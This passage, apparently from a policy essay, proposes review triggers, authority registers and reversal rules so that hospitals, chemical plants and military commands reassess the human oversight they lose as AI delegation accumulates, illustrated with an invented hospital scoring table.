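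These objections are convincing against a system that monitors everything and gives every alarm a full review, but they are much weaker against a narrower one. If the hospital monitored only its ten most dangerous decisions, it would expect 2.4 false alarms a year, though it would miss any dangerous change elsewhere. Much of the numerical argument also doesn't apply to structural triggers, such as the loss of the last independent check.

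A short screening can keep the workload down. Suppose a hospital makes 300 changes a year, a screening takes ten minutes and a full review takes 40 hours. Fully reviewing every change would take 12,000 hours, while screening all 300 and fully reviewing 15 would take 50 + 600 = 650 hours. Similarly, Olsen writes that engineers at plants may hesitate to bother a specialist with a simple question, although many specialists would rather answer it at the start than fix a problem later.

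The screener could check whether a change alters any entry in the authority register, such as the default or the time to object. A repair that alters none would be exempt. The screener would still record it, so a later reviewer could check a sample of the exemptions for mistakes. This answers most of the practical objections, but only if the screener is independent and understands the work, because a mistaken exemption would keep a change out of every later review.

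### Disputes about evidence and disputes about risk

Research could settle some of these disagreements. Hospitals could introduce accumulation triggers at different times, in random order, and compare how many planted errors staff caught, how often reviews found a serious problem and how long reviews delayed improvements. They could also test proposed thresholds on old records to estimate false alarms. Such work would test whether the results in *Accelerate* apply to decisions about patients, which nobody should assume either way.

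Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose a review rule delayed the detection of 58 cancers and prevented two wrongful discharges that would have been fatal. People could disagree about whether to adopt the rule, because the harms differ in severity and certainty and fall on different patients. They could also disagree about how long a hospital may leave a known security flaw open while it checks the repair.

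The threshold involves both kinds of dispute. A planted-error test can estimate how many more mistakes nurses miss when software decides 20% of destinations instead of 10%. People responsible for the patients should decide how many missed mistakes are acceptable, and the supplier or project manager should not make that decision alone.

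## Which rules together would force a reassessment?

Each sector's rules cover part of creeping automation, so the seven rules below combine them for a hospital department. They are a proposal based on comparing the sectors, and nobody has tested them as a set.

The rules use two kinds of review. A focused review covers one decision, such as where a low-risk patient goes at night. A full review covers the whole department, including its software, staffing and working practices.

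1. **Authority register.** The hospital records who or what settles each dangerous decision, and keeps every earlier version of the record. This adapts Bara's delegation registry and the version numbers in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*.
2. **Fixed baseline.** Reviewers compare each change with the department at its last full review, and only another full review can move that baseline. The model is the FDA's comparison with the last cleared device.
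3. **Event trigger.** A change to a default, to the time staff have to object or to a human post needs a focused review before it takes effect. A default here is what a patient gets unless somebody intervenes, such as a place in the queue, a treatment or a destination. A change that would leave a dangerous decision without an independent check needs a full review. The rule on posts comes from Fairfax's reading of the plant rule, and the rule on defaults extends the EU guidance on closed-loop medical software.
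4. **Accumulation trigger.** Every change gets a score, and a full review must come before any change that would take the total since the baseline to a set limit. This follows the FDA's instruction to assess changes together. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a related warning for banks, based on how much of a process software performs.
5. **Calendar limit.** A full review takes place at least every 18 months, even if nobody has recorded a change. This shortens E.ON's five-year cycle, which Holroyd and colleagues describe.
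6. **Outcome trigger.** A full review follows if nurses catch too few planted errors, or if the software's success rate falls below a set level. As Azevedo recommends, the hospital measures that rate before anyone corrects the output.
7. **Purchasing clause.** Suppliers deliver new AI features switched off, and the features stay off until an independent person has screened them. This strengthens M-25-22, under which US agencies need only consider asking for notice. The memorandum it replaced was stricter. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*, contractors had to notify the agency and obtain its acceptance before adding AI features.

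The purchasing clause should also cover AI that contractors use in their own work. A company that reads a hospital's scans overnight might start using AI without changing anything the hospital can see. OMB tells agencies to consider requiring suppliers to disclose such use.

### What makes a trigger binding

The Nunn-McCurdy rules on defence costs are a useful model because a programme ends if officials do nothing. Under the U.S. Code, after a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense has 60 days from the cost report's due date to certify the programme to Congress, with an analysis of the root cause. A programme that continues generally loses its most recent milestone approval, and the Pentagon can sign few new contracts for it until it receives a new approval.

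It is unclear how well this works. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports an average of 2.4 breaches a year over the ten years from 2012, down from about 5.7 over the 13 years from 1997. The threat of termination may have helped, but the mix of programmes also changed. The fact sheet *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* argues that the mechanism "isn't working".

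In a hospital, the register would set off most triggers automatically, but staff also need a way to start a review when they notice something the register missed. Bara lets any team member reduce an AI system's autonomy without formal approval, but increasing it takes at least three to eight work cycles of good results. A night nurse could have a similar right to demand a screening. The screening should be short, because *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them without checking them properly.

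The reviewers should come from outside the project and examine software and staffing together. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) wants business, technical and governance staff to separately approve any measurement of authority, because each group can spot errors that the others would miss. A hospital might choose a senior nurse, a software engineer and a patient-safety officer, all from other departments. It should also name the person who can stop a change before any dispute arises.

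A proposed change needs no deadline, since it simply waits for its review. Calendar and outcome triggers concern a system already in use, so here the full review should finish within 60 days. The chief executive could grant one extension of 30 days, in writing and with reasons. If the review is still unfinished after that:

- all further additions stop, except security repairs that leave decision authority unchanged
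- the last approved configuration returns, if a recent rehearsal has shown that this is safe.

US civilian agencies already face a similar consequence. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or memorandum M-25-21, requires them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use of AI that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

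### Why automatic reversal can be dangerous

Suppose the invented hospital missed a deadline in month 24 and automatically returned to its arrangements from month 0, when nurses assessed every patient unaided. If 12 patients arrive in the busiest hour and each assessment takes six minutes, assessing them all takes 72 minutes of nursing time. Two nurses could finish within the hour, but the hospital now has only one at night, so two patients would still be waiting when the hour ended. That nurse may also be out of practice, and the old software may lack later security fixes.

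Hiring a second nurse would solve only part of this. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues point out that an organisation that loses tacit knowledge, the judgment people gain from years of practice, cannot rebuild it on demand. It can usually automate a preserved job later, so wrongly automating a job is harder to correct than wrongly keeping one.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people maintain their ability to adapt by exploring problems themselves. If AI gradually replaces too much of that exploration, the ability can collapse, and using less AI afterwards may not restore it. In that case, the organisation would also need another measure, such as intensive training, to bring people back above the threshold. The model leaves out differences between workers, so it shows that this can happen but not how common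 it is.

A hospital should therefore treat its last approved configuration as safe only if staff have rehearsed it within, say, the past six months and enough of them are on the rota. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that a hospital can adopt AI and keep its human capacity only if it maintains that capacity as part of the system. Regular rehearsals would maintain it and also show when the hospital is losing the ability to go back to that configuration.

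If a rehearsal fails, the hospital could keep the software running, stop further additions and bring in extra nurses. It could also reverse only the most dangerous default, so that patients stay in the department unless a nurse sends them to the clinic. The waiting room would be fuller, but a busy nurse could no longer send someone away by failing to respond.

### The eight changes under these rules

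The hospital and the scores below are invented. A change gets one point if it alters what staff read or suggests a judgment. It gets two points each for setting a default, limiting the time to object, and sending a patient elsewhere. It gets three points if it hides warnings or removes a person who checks. A full review is due when the total reaches eight.

The table assumes that every review approves the change as proposed. After each full review, the baseline moves and the total returns to zero.

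| No. | Month | Change | Score | Running total | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Software summarises notes | 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 4 | Software suggests a triage score | 1 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 7 | Score sorts the queue | 2 | 4 | Event (default): focused review |
| 4 | 10 | Software pre-fills orders | 2 | 6 | Event (default): focused review |
| 5 | 14 | Screen hides alerts | 3 | 9 | Accumulation: full review |
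| 6 | 17 | Hospital removes second night nurse | 3 | 3 | Event (post and last independent check): full review |
| 7 | 21 | Software reroutes patients after five minutes | 6 | 6 | Event (default and time to object): focused review |
| 8 | 24 | Agent arranges discharge | 2 | 8 | Accumulation: full review |

The accumulation trigger catches the hidden alerts, even though they change no default, objection time or post. It also catches the discharge agent, which looks like clerical help when considered alone. Reviewers in month 17 would have to ask whether one nurse can assess everyone on a busy night, and reviewers in month 21 would have to ask whether five minutes is long enough for that nurse to object, though either group could still reach the wrong answer.

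Three full reviews in ten months would be a lot of work. The hospital could avoid two of them by proposing changes 5 to 8 together, which would also let the reviewers see how the changes interact.

Different scores or limits would change the dates:

| What differs | Full reviews (month) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14, 17, 24 | Reviewers examine the hidden alerts before they take effect |
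| The limit is 10 | 17 | The alerts are hidden for three months before a review |
| The limit is 5 | 10, 17, 21 | The first review is probably a false alarm |
| Hiding alerts scores 1 | 17, 24 | The alerts are hidden for three months before a review |

With a limit of five, the fourth change brings the total to six and triggers a full review in month 10. Two nurses still work each night then, staff can see every alert and a doctor signs every order, so the review would probably find nothing serious. It would also move the baseline, so when the hospital hid the alerts four months later, the total would be only three and nobody would review that change until month 17. In this case, a stricter limit gives worse protection. The hospital could fix this by adding hidden alerts to the event trigger.

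The Pentagon's cost rules can also raise alarms for reasons other than poor cost control. Some breaches occurred because the Pentagon decided to buy fewer units, which raised the cost of each one.

The full review in month 17 appears in every row because the hospital holds one whenever a change would remove the last independent check, regardless of the scores. If the hospital dropped that rule and set the score limit at 20, the calendar limit would trigger its first full review in month 18, a month after the nurse had left.

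Reasonable people could disagree about whether hiding alerts deserves one point or three. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts using their scoring may also rate the same job differently, and that nobody has yet measured how often this happens. They also warn that an institution could adjust the settings to justify cost-cutting, so they require a dated, signed record of every change to a weight or threshold. A hospital should keep the same kind of record, and the reviewers should set the scores, not the manager who wants the change.

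### Chemical plants and military commands

A chemical plant could send all the triggers through its existing management-of-change procedure, with reviewers from another site. It would need a different rule on reversal, because switching off control software during production could force a shutdown and restart, and the Texas City explosion happened during a restart. The plant should immediately stop adding automation, but return to the earlier configuration only at a planned shutdown or by a method that operators have tested.

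It would also need outcome triggers for physical drift. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partners from six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for critical infrastructure. CISA warns that models of industrial processes can drift over time and that AI may lead to safety processes being bypassed. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the guidance also recommends asking suppliers for information about the ability to disable AI features. A plant needs that information before it can enforce the purchasing clause.

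In a military command, secrecy limits who can review a system. M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems, and the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses. The Nunn-McCurdy rules also exclude highly sensitive classified programmes. Reviewers from another command who have security clearance could report to the congressional defence committees. The department could still publish how many reviews were due and how many were late, unless those figures would help an enemy.

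In urgent cases, the review could come after the update. If an enemy starts using a new kind of drone, a commander may need an update that day. The commander could use it at once, but its score would count immediately and the review would have to follow within 30 days, with one extension at most. If that deadline passed without a review, further additions would stop. The existing system should not switch back automatically while troops depend on it, so a named senior officer outside the unit would decide whether and when to switch it back.

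### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several recent proposals contain parts of this rule set. M-25-21, which is already in force, requires large US agencies to have an AI governance board, chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent. The board includes officials from information technology, budget and legal offices, and from personnel and purchasing where relevant. It could therefore consider a staffing cut and a software purchase together, though it isn't required to consider the combined effect of successive changes. The memorandum also directs agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses where possible. That could lead an agency to review related additions together, or just to approve each one faster.

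Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have the most explicit measure of accumulation. They call it automation debt:

automation density = minutes in automated subtasks ÷ minutes in all subtasks

A warning appears when the density reaches 80%. In one example, a bank divides loan processing into five subtasks of equal length. Its assessments find each one safe to automate, but automating all five gives a density of 100% and sets off the warning. If regulation requires a person to supervise the underwriting, the density is 80% and no warning appears.

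That exception is risky because a legally required supervisor may have too little time or information to intervene. The measure also has no fixed baseline, so a process could go from 10% to 79% automated without a warning. The paper does not say what a bank must do after a warning, but it does call for a quarterly re-evaluation of automated roles, where someone could at least raise the question.

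Shariff would measure the difference between documented authority and how people use it in practice, drawing on decision logs, working relationships and interviews. This could reveal a veto that exists only on paper, which an authority register might miss. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry independent of both AI operators and the organisations that deploy their systems. It would permanently record changes to each system's authorisation, which could be revoked after events such as an unauthorised learning update. That would make records harder to rewrite, but a registry of AI systems might not record staffing changes, such as the loss of a nurse.

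| Proposal or rule | What it covers | What prompts action | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vought | A US agency's uses of AI | A schedule or a significant modification | In force since April 2025 |
| Holroyd and colleagues | An energy site and its organisation | Five years, or possibly an annual questionnaire | Pilot at one site |
| Bara | Tasks that a team gives to AI | A critical error, or too many errors in two successive cycles | No field test |
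| Rodríguez Arias and colleagues | Jobs and processes in a bank | A risk score, or 80% automation | Pilots under way, no results |
| Shariff | Authority across a company | A gap between documented and actual authority | Pilot planned |
| *Law at the Speed of AI* | Registered AI systems | A breach, a legal change or an unauthorised update | Proposal |

No one appears to have published a test of whether any of these arrangements makes an institution reassess accumulated delegation. E.ON's pilot comes closest because its workshop looked for accumulated change at a working site, but the pilot concerned energy equipment and organisation rather than AI.
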